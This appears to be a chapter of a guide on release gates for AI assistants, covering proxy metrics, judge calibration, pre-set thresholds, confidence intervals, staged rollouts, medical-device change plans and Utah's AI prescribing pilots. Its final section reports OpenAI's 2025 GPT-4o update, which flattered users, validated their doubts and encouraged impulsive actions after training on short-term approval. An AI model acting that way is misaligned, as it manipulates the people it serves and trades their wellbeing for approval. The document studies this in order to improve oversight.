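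Early versions of an outcome don't always predict it well. Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop where experimenters said that these proxies may do badly for infrequent events such as travel bookings, for new products, and for radical changes to existing products. A support company has the same difficulty with very expensive mistakes, because the first two days of a test will contain even fewer of them than the first seven.

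### Google's estimate of proxy quality

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, studied 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system at Google. They define proxy quality as the correlation between the proxy effect a team measures in a new test and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

$$\mathrm{quality} = \frac{\mathrm{corr}(\text{true proxy effect},\ \text{true outcome effect})}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{\text{error variance of the proxy effect}}{\text{variance of true proxy effects}}}}$$

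The numerator is high when the proxy moves with the outcome, and the denominator is low when the team can measure the proxy precisely. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test. In a small test, a precise measure with a weaker link to the outcome may be more useful than a noisy one with a stronger link, but the stronger link matters more as the test grows and the error shrinks.

The researchers started with three short-term measures that experts considered relevant to long-term satisfaction. Their qualities were 0.258, 0.174 and 0.030. The best combination, which adjusted the weights to the size of each test, reached 0.302. If the effects are normally distributed around zero, such a proxy moves in the same direction as long-term satisfaction about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The corresponding quality in Schultzberg's example is 0.69. If it were 0.302 and his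 other figures stayed the same, his rule would release fewer than one change in 1,000 without an A/B test.

These were live measures from tests with roughly a million to 100 million users each, so small samples don't explain the low quality. Recommendation systems may be an unusually hard case, since long-term satisfaction depends on much besides one change. Still, the result suggests that expert judgment of a measure's relevance isn't enough reason to assume it predicts the outcome.

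Tripuraneni and colleagues also show how a raw correlation can be too high. At Google, the random errors in many proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the errors in the long-term outcome, because both measurements came from the same users. In an exaggerated artificial example, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2 and the errors one of 0.7, with twice as much error variance as real variance. The observed correlation would then be about 0.53, making the proxy look much better than it is. This is the opposite of Schultzberg's case, where unrelated errors made the proxy look worse than it was. A team therefore has to know whether its two measurements share users before it can correct the correlation.

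### Checking a judge against trusted labels

A company with only a few past A/B tests can use the method in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which needs a small set of trusted labels instead of a large collection of tests. A trusted label is an expensive measurement that the team really cares about, such as an expert's verdict or a customer's later behaviour.

In this method, a cheap judge scores every answer, and the team obtains trusted labels for a small random sample from the current version. The team then fits a curve that converts judge scores into expected labels. For example, if answers that the judge rates at 0.9 have an average trusted label of 0.7, the curve converts 0.9 to 0.7. The curve can also account for answer length, since judges often favour long answers regardless of quality. For each new version, the team generates answers, converts their judge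 scores and averages the results. It also corrects for the average error on the labelled answers and widens the confidence interval to account for uncertainty in the curve.

The curve may not fit a new version, even if the questions are the same. If the new version writes in a style that the judge overrates, an answer the judge scores at 0.9 may deserve only 0.5. The team therefore collects about 50 to 200 trusted labels for each new version and tests whether the average difference between the labels and the predictions is zero. If it isn't, the team either refits the curve or stops reporting an absolute score for that version.

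Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 questions people had asked chatbots. They compared five versions: a Llama model, the same model with a different random seed, a larger model, one with a different prompt, and one instructed to give poor, confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the trusted labels. With labels for 5% of the answers, the method ranked 99% of the pairs of versions correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling every answer.

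Across all sample sizes and label shares, the method ordered 94% of the pairs correctly, compared with 91% for the raw judge scores. Four of the ten pairs included the deliberately poor version, which should have been easy to rank. Absolute scores improved much more than ranking did. The typical error fell by about 70%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the intervals from raw judge scores never contained it.

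The check on new versions passed three of the four and flagged the deliberately poor one, whose quality the curve had overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was an extreme case, and the check could miss a smaller error. If the differences between labels and predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, a check with 100 labels has a margin of error of about 0.04, which may be larger than the difference between two serious candidates. Errors on different kinds of question can also cancel out, as they can in a pooled ECE.

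In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini graded its own answers, and the curve overestimated them by 0.065. A company should therefore run the check if the assistant and the judge use the same model.

The team also has to generate new answers with each version. Landesberg and Narayan tried to skip this step by reweighting the old version's logged answers to resemble a new version's. This put 47% of the pairs in the right order, no better than chance, partly because the old version had rarely written the kinds of answer typical of the new versions.

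The labelled sample has to resemble the cases on which the team uses the curve. In another experiment, about half of the cases were positive. A curve fitted to a sample with 30% or 70% positive cases gave estimates that were off by about 0.14. The older correction, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, stayed nearly unbiased. When the samples matched, however, the curve's confidence intervals were about nine times narrower than the older correction's.

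The main limitation is that the trusted labels came from GPT-5, a stronger model, rather than from users. The experiment shows that a cheap model can predict an expensive model's verdicts, but both may give high scores to answers that don't solve anyone's problem. A support company could use its real outcome as the trusted label. Its logs show which of the old version's cases were resolved, so the company can fit the curve before releasing anything. But it can't check the curve on the new version until some customers have received the new version's answers and a week has passed. With 200 such cases and a resolution rate of around 80%, the margin of error would be between five and six percentage points, so the check could reveal a badly misleading judge but would miss an error of a point or two.

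## Setting thresholds before the results are known

A release gate needs a threshold as well as a measure that predicts the outcome. Schultzberg's formula calculates the threshold from a record of past A/B tests, which can take years to build. A company without that record can work backwards from the harm it is willing to tolerate.

### From tolerable harm to a number

Suppose the support assistant sends 50,000 answers a week straight to customers, and the company worries about invented policy. Its human agents mislead about one customer in 100 by misstating a policy. The company decides to accept the same rate from the assistant, which means up to 500 misled customers a week. A review of past cases finds that one in five answers with an unsupported claim misleads the customer. The others contain harmless additions, such as advice to keep the receipt. The tolerable share of answers with an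 unsupported claim is then:

$$\frac{\text{tolerable harm rate}}{\text{chance that a failure causes harm}} = \frac{0.01}{0.2} = 0.05$$

The documents therefore have to support every claim in at least 95% of answers. This is stricter than the company's original gate, which required support for 97% of claims. For answers with five claims, the new requirement is equivalent to supporting about 99% of claims.

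The precision of the threshold depends heavily on how many answers the review covered. If it covered 50 answers and found ten that misled customers, the true share could be from 11% to 33%, and the threshold from 91% to 97%. With 500 answers and the same share, the threshold lies between 94% and 96%. The calculation covers only invented policy, so the company needs a separate limit for answers that are wrong for other reasons, such as an outdated help page.

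The company's costs already imply that answers skipping human review must be right at least 90% of the time. The gate can test this accuracy directly, which is better than limiting ECE because small samples inflate ECE and it doesn't show what the errors cost.

### Why the threshold comes before the test

Suppose the new version gives 2,000 test answers and 94.6% of them are fully supported. An engineer looks through the 108 failures and finds 16 on questions that seem unfair. Removing those questions raises the score to 95.4%, above the requirement. The engineer may be right about all 16, but nobody would have looked for unfair questions if the version had scored well. Corrections that people make after seeing a result therefore tend to favour release. Changing the scoring rules can affect the score even more, since the way the team counts refusals can alone move it from 0.63 to 0.93.

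In *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, Catapang (2026) calls this "post-hoc threshold tuning" and proposes gates with success criteria fixed in advance, but hasn't yet tested whether they work. For the support company, this means writing down the threshold, the source of the questions, the scoring rules and the sample size before the test. A date on the plan, preferably from a system that keeps every past version of a file, shows that the plan came first. The plan also needs a named owner who answers for the harm and can refuse an exception. The owner shouldn't be the person whose project is waiting for the release.

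People can still depart from a written plan, but the plan lets others see that they did. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, studied assistants that follow a conversation and offer short hints, such as a name the user is trying to remember. They time-stamped their analysis plan before collecting any human ratings, then departed from it three times. They looked at one annotator's scores during the study, stopped early with ratings for 32 of the 100 planned dialogues, and changed how they handled missing ratings after seeing the data. They disclose all three departures, so readers can take them into account.

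### Intervals and sample size

A measured rate is only an estimate, so the gate should compare the threshold with an interval. If a share p of n answers pass, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the true rate is approximately:

$$p - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose 96% of the answers are fully supported and the requirement is 95%. With 400 answers, the lower bound is about 94.4%, so the version fails. With 2,000 answers, it is about 95.3%, and the version passes. (Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for rates near 100%, gives 94.1% and 95.2%, so the decisions are the same.)

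Small samples also block good versions. A version with a true rate of 96% would pass about a quarter of the time with 400 answers and almost three quarters of the time with 2,000. The formula assumes answers are independent. Claims from the same answer usually aren't independent, so 2,000 claims from 400 answers are weaker evidence than 2,000 separate answers.

The team also uses the interval to choose among the gate's three decisions. It goes on if the lower bound is above the threshold, stops if the upper bound is below it, and gathers more evidence otherwise. In the three-band assistant's top band, 88% of 500 answers were right, with bounds of 85.6% and 90.4%. The required 90% falls between them, so the team needs more answers. If 88% of 1,000 answers had been right, the upper bound would be 89.7% and the team would stop.

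A team that keeps adding answers and retesting will sometimes pass a bad version by luck. The team should therefore set the number of attempts in advance. If it allows one extra round and uses a 97.5% confidence bound each time, a version that falls short of the requirement has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

### Harms too rare to appear in the sample

If a harm occurs in a share r of conversations, the probability of seeing none in 300 is (1 − r)^300, which is 5% when r is about 1%. A test that finds no harm in 300 conversations is therefore still consistent with a rate of about one in 100. After n conversations without harm, the 95% upper bound on r is about 3/n.

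The assistant in the first example promised a very expensive refund once in 20,000 conversations. To show that a new version does so less often, the team would need about 60,000 conversations with no such promise. The team can learn more from 300 conversations written to provoke one, although the 1% bound then applies only to such attempts. It can also use ordinary code to block any refund above a fixed amount, whatever the assistant writes.

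A rule that allows no failures gets harder to pass as the test grows. A version that fails on one adversarial attempt in 1,000 would miss the threshold about 26% of the time on a test of 300 attempts and about 95% of the time on a test of 3,000. If the company can tolerate one failure in 1,000, a larger test should allow a few failures.

### Combining measures

If a release has to pass five independent gates and each wrongly blocks 5% of good versions, together they block about 23% (1 − 0.95^5). If each wrongly blocked only 1%, together they would block about 5%. In practice, measures tend to overlap, so the combined figure is somewhat lower. The team can block fewer good versions by using larger samples and dropping any measure it can't connect to a harm.

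If a rule releases a change for improving any one of five measures, and each measure independently has a 5% chance of showing an improvement that isn't real, a useless change will qualify about 23% of the time. Adding required gates doesn't make a bad release more likely, because a version that invents too much policy still has to pass the groundedness gate.

Averaging the measures is also a problem, because a high average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a version of the assistant scores 0.98 for groundedness, 0.95 for accuracy, 0.99 for tone, 0.99 for speed and 0.60 for following the refund rules. The average is 0.902, which passes a threshold of 0.90, although the assistant breaks the refund rules in 40% of the relevant cases. Setting a separate minimum for each measure where failure would be serious prevents this. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (Gibert, Despujols and Rochet, 2026),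 a study of AI-written banking presentations, uses eight criteria that add up to 100 points, but a single figure that the reader can't verify rules out the verdict "send as is", whatever the total.

Averages over customers can hide failures too. If 97% of answers to 1,900 private customers are fully supported but only 77% of answers to 100 business customers are, the overall rate is 96%. Each important group therefore needs its own minimum and enough answers to test it. Requiring a lower bound of 95% for each of six groups could take 12,000 answers. The company can instead set a lower minimum for each group, such as 90%. If a group's true rate is around 96%, 300 answers from that group are enough to test this minimum.

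### Fixed minimums and comparisons with the current version

A new version can meet a fixed minimum score even if it is much worse than the current one. If 99% of the current version's answers are fully supported and 96% of the new version's are, the new version meets a 95% minimum even though its failure rate is four times as high. The score also depends on the questions, so a version may pass only because this month's questions are easy.

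The alternative is to require that the new version be at most a set margin worse than the current one. Both versions answer the same questions, so easy questions help them equally. The company can also base the margin on the harm it will tolerate. If it accepts at most 150 more misled customers a week in return for a faster model, it can allow 750 more answers that the documents don't support, or 1.5% of 50,000. If the two versions are equally good and get different results on 4% of 2,000 shared questions, the margin of error is about 0.7 points, and the new version passes about 96% of the time.

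A system can fail this kind of test even when its average rating is close to the other system's. Talukder and Haque had people rate hints on a five-point scale and set a margin of 0.25 points. The average ratings of their single-model assistant and a similar two-model system differed by 0.04 in one comparison and 0.02 in another. But the intervals extended down to −0.31 and −0.35, so a loss larger than the margin remained possible. Ending the study early made such a result more likely because fewer ratings give wider intervals.

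Margins allow small losses to add up. If every update loses one point, ten updates take the rate from 97% to 87%, and each passes a margin of 1.5 points with a large enough sample. Medical researchers call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found that it occurred regularly in simulations when the rule for approving updates didn't control its error rate over the whole series. Two rules designed to control that rate limited bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates. But according to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), the guarantee behind such rules holds only if the data don't change over time. A simpler protection is to compare each update with the first released version as well as the current one, and to keep a fixed minimum.

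### Thresholds after a change of model or judge

A confidence threshold applies only to the model it was set for. Talukder and Haque compared six models that decide when to offer a hint. Each gives a score between 0 and 1 and offers a hint if the score is above a threshold. They looked for the threshold at which each model would interrupt in only 2% of the moments when no hint was needed. The highest of these thresholds was more than three times the lowest.

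Using another model's threshold lowered F1 by as much as 28 points, in the case of a small Gemma model. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed hints and needless interruptions. Applying a threshold to new conversations with the same model lowered F1 by at most 0.4 points across 21 systems. The model that ranked the moments best was also the worst calibrated, with an ECE several times that of the best-calibrated one. A company that chose it for its ranking would have to reset the threshold or recalibrate the scores.

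These results come from one main set of conversations, most written by a language model, but the lesson applies to the support assistant. When the company changes models, it should keep the requirement that 90% of unreviewed answers be right and find a new confidence cut-off that meets it. It should choose the cut-off on one set of graded answers and test it on another.

A false-alarm limit also needs to account for the number of cases it applies to. One of the hint systems interrupted in only 3.5% of the moments that needed no hint. Because only 12% of all moments needed one, those interruptions still made up 23.5% of its hints.

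AI judges cause similar problems. Gibert and colleagues had Claude Opus grade 17 banking presentations out of 100 and give a verdict on whether each could go out, if necessary after a round of corrections. In each of two rounds, it graded every file twice without any changes to the file. The verdict changed in 7 of the 34 pairs, all on presentations that scored between 66 and 80. With a fixed cut-off of 70 points, only three decisions would have changed, although the researchers chose that cut-off using the same data. They recommend using the score instead of the verdict when a result is close to the threshold.

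The scores were noisy too. Two gradings of the same presentation could easily differ by eight points. Scores given in the same session also tended to rise and fall together, so averaging over all 17 presentations removed less of the noise than expected.

The standard can change even when the judge is named. Claude Sonnet gave one set of presentations an average of 86.8 and would have sent five as they were. Five days later it gave the same files 73.8 and would have sent none. The cause wasn't identified, but it may have been the settings, the tools or an update to the model. Across eight judges, the average for another set ranged from 75.5 to 93.4, so a threshold of 80 would have been stricter with some judges than with others. The study had no ratings from bankers, so it doesn't show which judge was right. The support company should therefore keep the judge's settings fixed, score the old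 and new versions together, and repeat the grading when a result is close.

### Criteria fixed in advance for medical devices

Medical regulators have made such criteria part of formal approval. In the US, a manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to an authorised device. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review.

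FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) advises manufacturers to define the acceptance criteria and statistical tests in advance, and to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest one. In one example, a patient monitor must give significantly fewer false alarms while its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. If a change fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't make the change. It can repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The guidance is not binding, but the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that a change that can't meet an authorised plan's criteria needs a new submission.

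One device's numerical targets are public. In February 2023, FDA authorised software from the company Caption Health with a plan for future changes, such as training on more data. The software uses ultrasound videos to estimate ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* gives the main criteria for updates and the existing version's results on 186 patient studies:

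| Measure | Required | Existing version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of selected clips that show the right view | 80% | Over 97% |
| Share of the right clips that the software finds | 80% | Over 96% |
| Typical error, combined views | Below 9.2 points | 7.2 to 8.0 points |
| Typical error, single view | Below 11.024 points | 7.8 and 8.3 points |

The plan includes a form of calibration test. The software gives each estimate an expected error, such as plus or minus 6 points, and an updated version has to show that this range matches its actual errors. The plan also requires a minimum share of new test data and limits how often the manufacturer can reuse a test set, because developers can gradually fit the software to a test they keep reusing.

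The existing version's typical error with the best available view was 7.21 points, with a 95% interval from 6.62 to 7.74, well below the target of 9.2. An update with a typical error of 8.5 points, 18% higher, would probably still meet the published target if it were tested on the same number of patients. The published list isn't complete, so the plan may also contain a comparison with earlier versions. FDA's summary doesn't explain how the manufacturer arrived at 9.2 or 11.024. All these targets are proxies, because they measure agreement with experts rather than whether patients do better.

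In June 2026, FDA wrote this type of device into US regulations. The Federal Register order, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), requires enough test cases from important patient groups to calculate confidence intervals for each group. Australia's regulator, the TGA, has drafted guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), and an international forum of regulators, the IMDRF, finalised a document on them in August 2026. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, the forum expects that a manufacturer who revises an authorised plan will usually need a new authorisation, so the manufacturer can't simply relax a criterion after a failed test.

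### A gate for the support assistant

The company can put its own plan on one page. The gate below covers replacing the assistant's language model. The head of support signed it on 2 November 2026, a week before testing began.

| Measure | Threshold | Sample | Decision | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers that skip human review | 90% | 1,000 graded answers above the confidence cut-off; 1,000 others to choose the cut-off | Go on if the lower bound is at least 90%; stop if the upper bound is below 90%; otherwise grade 1,000 more, once | Head of support |
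| Answers with support for every claim | 95% | 2,000 answers | Same rule with 95%; otherwise check 2,000 more, once | Documentation manager |
| Loss of groundedness against the current version and the first released version | 1.5 points | The same 2,000 questions for all three versions | Go on if the interval rules out a larger loss; stop if it shows one; otherwise add 2,000 questions, once | Documentation manager |
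| Groundedness in each of six customer groups | 90% | At least 300 answers per group | Go on if every lower bound is at least 90%; stop if any upper bound is below 90%; otherwise double the sample for the unclear groups, once | Head of support |
| Unauthorised refund promises | None | 300 conversations written to provoke one | Stop after any promise; fix the cause and use 300 new conversations | Finance director |
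| Drift during testing: changes to the vendor's model, the judge, company policy or the mix of questions | No change that affects the results | Questions from the past 30 days; a weekly rerun of stored questions | Repeat the tests that the change affects | Engineering lead |

Every bound is one-sided at 97.5% because most rows allow a second attempt. Extra answers from small groups count only towards the group results, so they don't distort the overall rate.

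For groundedness, people recheck every answer the judge fails and a random 500 it passes. They correct the groundedness rate for the errors they find and widen its interval to allow for errors among the answers they didn't check. If 96% of the answers are grounded, and the judge passes 90% of grounded answers and fails 95% of ungrounded ones, this takes about 770 human checks per version instead of 2,000.

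The new model has to pass every row. The team records failed versions along with successful ones. It retires a set of test questions after three uses. Only the head of support can grant an exception, in writing and with a reason, and the owner of the failed row has to sign it too. If the model passes, the team can start the first stage of the rollout, with 1% of customers.

The gate expires on 30 April 2027, or earlier if the company's costs or policies change. The six-month limit is a guess, since there is little research on how long such evidence stays valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating AI agents and found only 14 that dealt mainly with validity over time.

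## Releasing in stages and checking the gate afterwards

If the new model passes the gate, the support company gives it to 1% of its customers. Two earlier stages, simulation and silent running, expose nobody and can catch problems that stored questions miss. After that, the share of customers grows as evidence about the outcome comes in. The company handles 100,000 conversations a week and needs seven days to see whether a customer writes again, so its plan could look like this:

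| Stage | What it can reveal | Shortest duration | What sends the version back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers | Failures that develop over several messages | One day | Missing a criterion fixed in advance |
| Silent running beside the current version | Speed, cost, crashes and hand-off rate on today's questions | One week | More errors or hand-offs than the plan allows |
| 1% of customers, with a human approving every reply | How often staff have to correct a reply | One week | Too many corrections, or one serious mistake |
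| 5% of customers, with spot checks | Customers' reactions and large falls in resolved cases | Two weeks | Too many complaints, hand-offs or repeat contacts |
| 50% of customers, as an A/B test | Smaller changes in resolved cases | Three weeks | A fall in resolved cases |
| Full release, with 5% of customers kept on the old version | Slow effects and rarer harms | Several months | Better results among customers on the old version |

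The stages before full release take about seven weeks.

### From simulation to full release

A simulation tests whole conversations, including the assistant's use of tools such as an order database. Alcobaça and colleagues at Nubank write down what a new version should improve and the result it must reach, then run the old and new versions under the same simulator settings. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes. Their simulations caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software to read the model's tool calls.

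The tools' answers are invented, however, so the simulation doesn't test delays, the bank's systems or side effects such as sending a customer two cards. The conversations are also only partly realistic. Nubank's experts correctly identified 35 of 50 simulated conversations as simulated and 42 of 50 real ones as real. Developing a version took 4.4 days with simulation and 21.2 days before it, but the later agent reused the earlier one's instructions and tools, so simulation may not account for all the time saved.

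In silent running, the new version drafts a reply to every live message, but customers see only the current version's reply. Both versions receive the same questions on the same day, so a change in the mix of customers can't distort the comparison. The team has to block the new version from taking actions, because it could otherwise issue a second refund. The team can fairly compare only the first replies, because customers then respond to the current version, and the new version might have taken the conversation in a different direction. This stage measures no outcome, so its length doesn't depend on the seven-day delay. One week covers both working days and the weekend.

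At the 1% stage, a human approves every reply, so the resolution rate reflects the assistant and the human together. The correction rate is more useful, and the team has it immediately. But reviewers who see a finished draft may approve it too readily. The team can test for this by adding drafts with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

The 5% stage is the first in which most replies reach customers unchecked. It needs one week to enrol customers and another to see whether the last of them write again. The A/B test needs two weeks for enrolment and one for follow-up. The team could save a week by moving from 5% to 50% without waiting for complete results, but about 50,000 more conversations would then go to the new version before those results were in.

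### What a small stage can miss

Suppose the new version causes a serious harm once in 5,000 conversations. The chance of seeing at least one case in 1,000 conversations is:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{5000}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.18$$

A week at 1% would therefore probably look perfectly safe. Small stages are also poor at detecting changes in the outcome. The last column below shows the smallest fall from a resolution rate of 82% that the team would have an 80% chance of detecting, using a test at the 5% level:

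| Share of customers | Conversations in a week | Chance of seeing the harm | Detectable fall in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 18% | 3.4 points |
| 5% | 5,000 | 63% | 1.6 points |
| 50% | 50,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.7 points |

These chances assume that somebody notices the harm. If staff read only a tenth of the conversations in the 5% stage, the chance that they read a harmful one is about 10%, not 63%.

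One case also doesn't show that the new version is worse, because the old one may cause the same harm. If the rate doubled from one to two in 5,000, a week of A/B testing would produce about 10 cases under the old version and 20 under the new one. A standard test would detect that difference a little less than half the time. For harms this rare, the company has to rely mainly on fixed limits in its software and on test conversations written to provoke the harm.

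### Repeated looks at the data

Teams want to check a rollout every day so that they can stop a bad version early, but an ordinary significance test keeps its stated error rate only if it is run once. If two versions are equally good, a single test at the 5% level finds a false difference 5% of the time. A team that tests after each of ten equal batches of customers, and stops at the first significant result, finds a false difference about 19% of the time, or about 25% with 20 batches. Half of these false results favour the new version and could cause a false release, while the other half could cause a needless rollback.

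A group sequential test solves this by requiring stronger evidence at the early looks. In the O'Brien–Fleming design with five looks, the team stops only if the difference exceeds 4.56 standard errors at the first look, 3.23 at the second, and 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04 at the last three. A single look at the end would require 1.96. The overall false-alarm rate stays at 5%, and the test needs only about 3% more customers than a single look. However, the team has to plan the looks in advance, and the first one can detect only a very large effect.

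For continuous monitoring, the team can use a running bet like the one Li used to detect changes in a judge. Suppose the company allows unsupported claims in 5% of answers and bets that the true rate is 10%. It starts with a stake of 1. Each answer with an unsupported claim multiplies the stake by 0.10/0.05, or 2. Each fully supported answer multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is:

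$$0.05\times 2+0.95\times\frac{0.90}{0.95}=1$$

As with Li's bet, raising the alarm at a stake of 20 therefore gives at most a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm. If the true rate is 10%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 150 answers.

This bet is poor at detecting smaller problems. If the true rate is 7%, the stake tends to shrink, so the alarm may never go off. To catch such problems, the team can divide its initial stake among bets on several rates, such as 7%, 10% and 15%, and add up the results. Any test of resolved cases should include only customers whose seven days are over, because recent customers who haven't yet had time to write again would make the new version look better than it is.

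### Rolling back

The team should write its rollback rule before the first stage. A single unauthorised refund promise can justify an immediate rollback, because the company already knows such a promise is unacceptable. The team needs a sequential test for events that also happen under the old version, such as complaints and hand-offs. A person should also have the authority to stop a stage when something that no measure covers looks wrong.

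A company can roll back quickly only if it has kept the old model, its instructions and its confidence threshold together and in working order. When Gupta and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, their agent stopped looking up customer data before it replied, until they added an explicit instruction to do so. Restoring the old model but keeping the new instructions could also change its behaviour. A rollback doesn't help customers who have already received a wrong answer, so the company also needs a record of who received which version.

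### Nubank's rollout

Nubank generally starts new versions at 1% to 5% of traffic. It launched each of the ten new versions of its card-delivery agent at 1%, then increased the share.

Live traffic can reveal problems that the simulation leaves out. For the agent that explains Nubank's products, satisfaction rose by 12.3 points, but the share of cases resolved without a human fell by 1.5 points. Gupta and colleagues attribute the fall to temporary failures in requests to the language model. A simulation could produce good answers without predicting how often the live service would be unavailable.

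Even a larger live test can miss a moderate harm. When Nubank replaced the model behind its card-management agent, Alcobaça and colleagues report that the change in satisfaction was not statistically significant, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 4.0 points to a rise of 1.6. If Nubank had decided to accept a fall of at most two points, this test wouldn't have shown that the new model met that limit.

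### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has applied staged release to AI systems that prescribe medicine. A state office can temporarily waive certain rules for a company and supervise the trial. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began offering AI-written prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the stages. At first, a physician must review every prescription before the pharmacy receives it. Once the AI has treated 100 patients this way, it prescribes for another 400 without prior review, and a physician checks those decisions weekly. After that, a physician reviews a monthly sample of at least 10%.

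Nolla tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before launch, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The company must report adverse events within 24 hours and tell the state how often the AI agrees with the reviewing physicians, according to Cybernews' *AI acne prescriptions in Utah start under review*.

A harm that affects one patient in 5,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 500 patients. Later checks can miss more common errors too. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% are wrong, a random check of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of the wrong ones. Even if the check includes one, the physician may not see it for weeks. The narrow choice of medicines is therefore an important part of the protection. The stages also depend on patient numbers, so if many people sign up quickly, the AI could reach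 the next stage before the first patients know whether their treatment has worked.

Utah has set agreement rates that another company's AI must reach before it moves on, though news reports on Nolla give no such rate. Legion Health's AI renews existing prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce requires it to agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which physicians review before the prescriptions go out. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and the agreement rate must exceed 99%. Monthly random checks follow.

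These requirements allow at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. With four in 250, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 3.6%, using a one-sided 95% bound. An AI with a true rate of 3% would pass the first stage about 13% of the time. Nine disagreements in the second stage would give a tighter bound of about 1.6%, but by then patients are receiving prescriptions that no physician has yet reviewed.

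A third company, Doctronic, uses AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI can act alone, and about 10% after that. Because each class has its own count, many easy renewals of one type of medicine don't qualify the AI to renew another.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports of agreement rates, with separate rates for the renewals the AI accepts and those it denies. Separate rates matter because a wrong acceptance could give a patient an unsafe medicine, while a wrong denial could interrupt treatment. Doctronic must also report its results on each phase's benchmarks, and either side can end the agreement at any time.

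In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter recommending that the pilot be suspended. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that physicians were still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The state kept the programme but later removed two drugs from the list.

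After about three months, Doctronic was still in its first phase and nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also states that there was no robust evidence of benefit, because the state had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. Physician agreement is a proxy for patients' health, so the state may reduce supervision before it knows whether patients are better off. Some benefits, such as faster renewals, may be impossible to measure while a physician has to approve each one.

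In *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Department of Commerce asks applicants to propose benchmarks for entering each phase and a procedure for returning to an earlier phase if performance gets worse. For the support company, this could mean going back from spot checks to human approval of every reply, without withdrawing the new version.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had passed the company's usual review.

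That review included offline evaluations of subjects such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness. Safety tests, some of which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experts also talked to the model to see how it behaved, and a small share of users tried it in an A/B test. OpenAI had tests for deception and hallucination (the invention of false information), but used them mainly to track progress rather than to block releases.

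The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, although their main concern was its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but it had no release test for it and had not told hands-on testers to look for it. The company chose to launch based on the favourable measurements, despite the testers' impressions.

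The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had clearly shown a problem. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce it, then began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid new faults.

One likely reason the A/B test missed the problem is that it measured short-term approval, which is a proxy even when it comes from real users. The test used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, comparisons between replies and usage patterns. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the update's training signals, so the test partly scored the model on the same kind of approval it had been trained to get. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes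 over time.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. Testing changes separately can't reveal such interactions, so teams have to test the combined version they intend to release.

A longer rollout would also have limited the exposure. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a 5% stage would have covered about 25 million of them. That would have been more than enough people for statistical purposes, but the stage would have helped only if OpenAI had measured sycophancy or paid attention to complaints about it.

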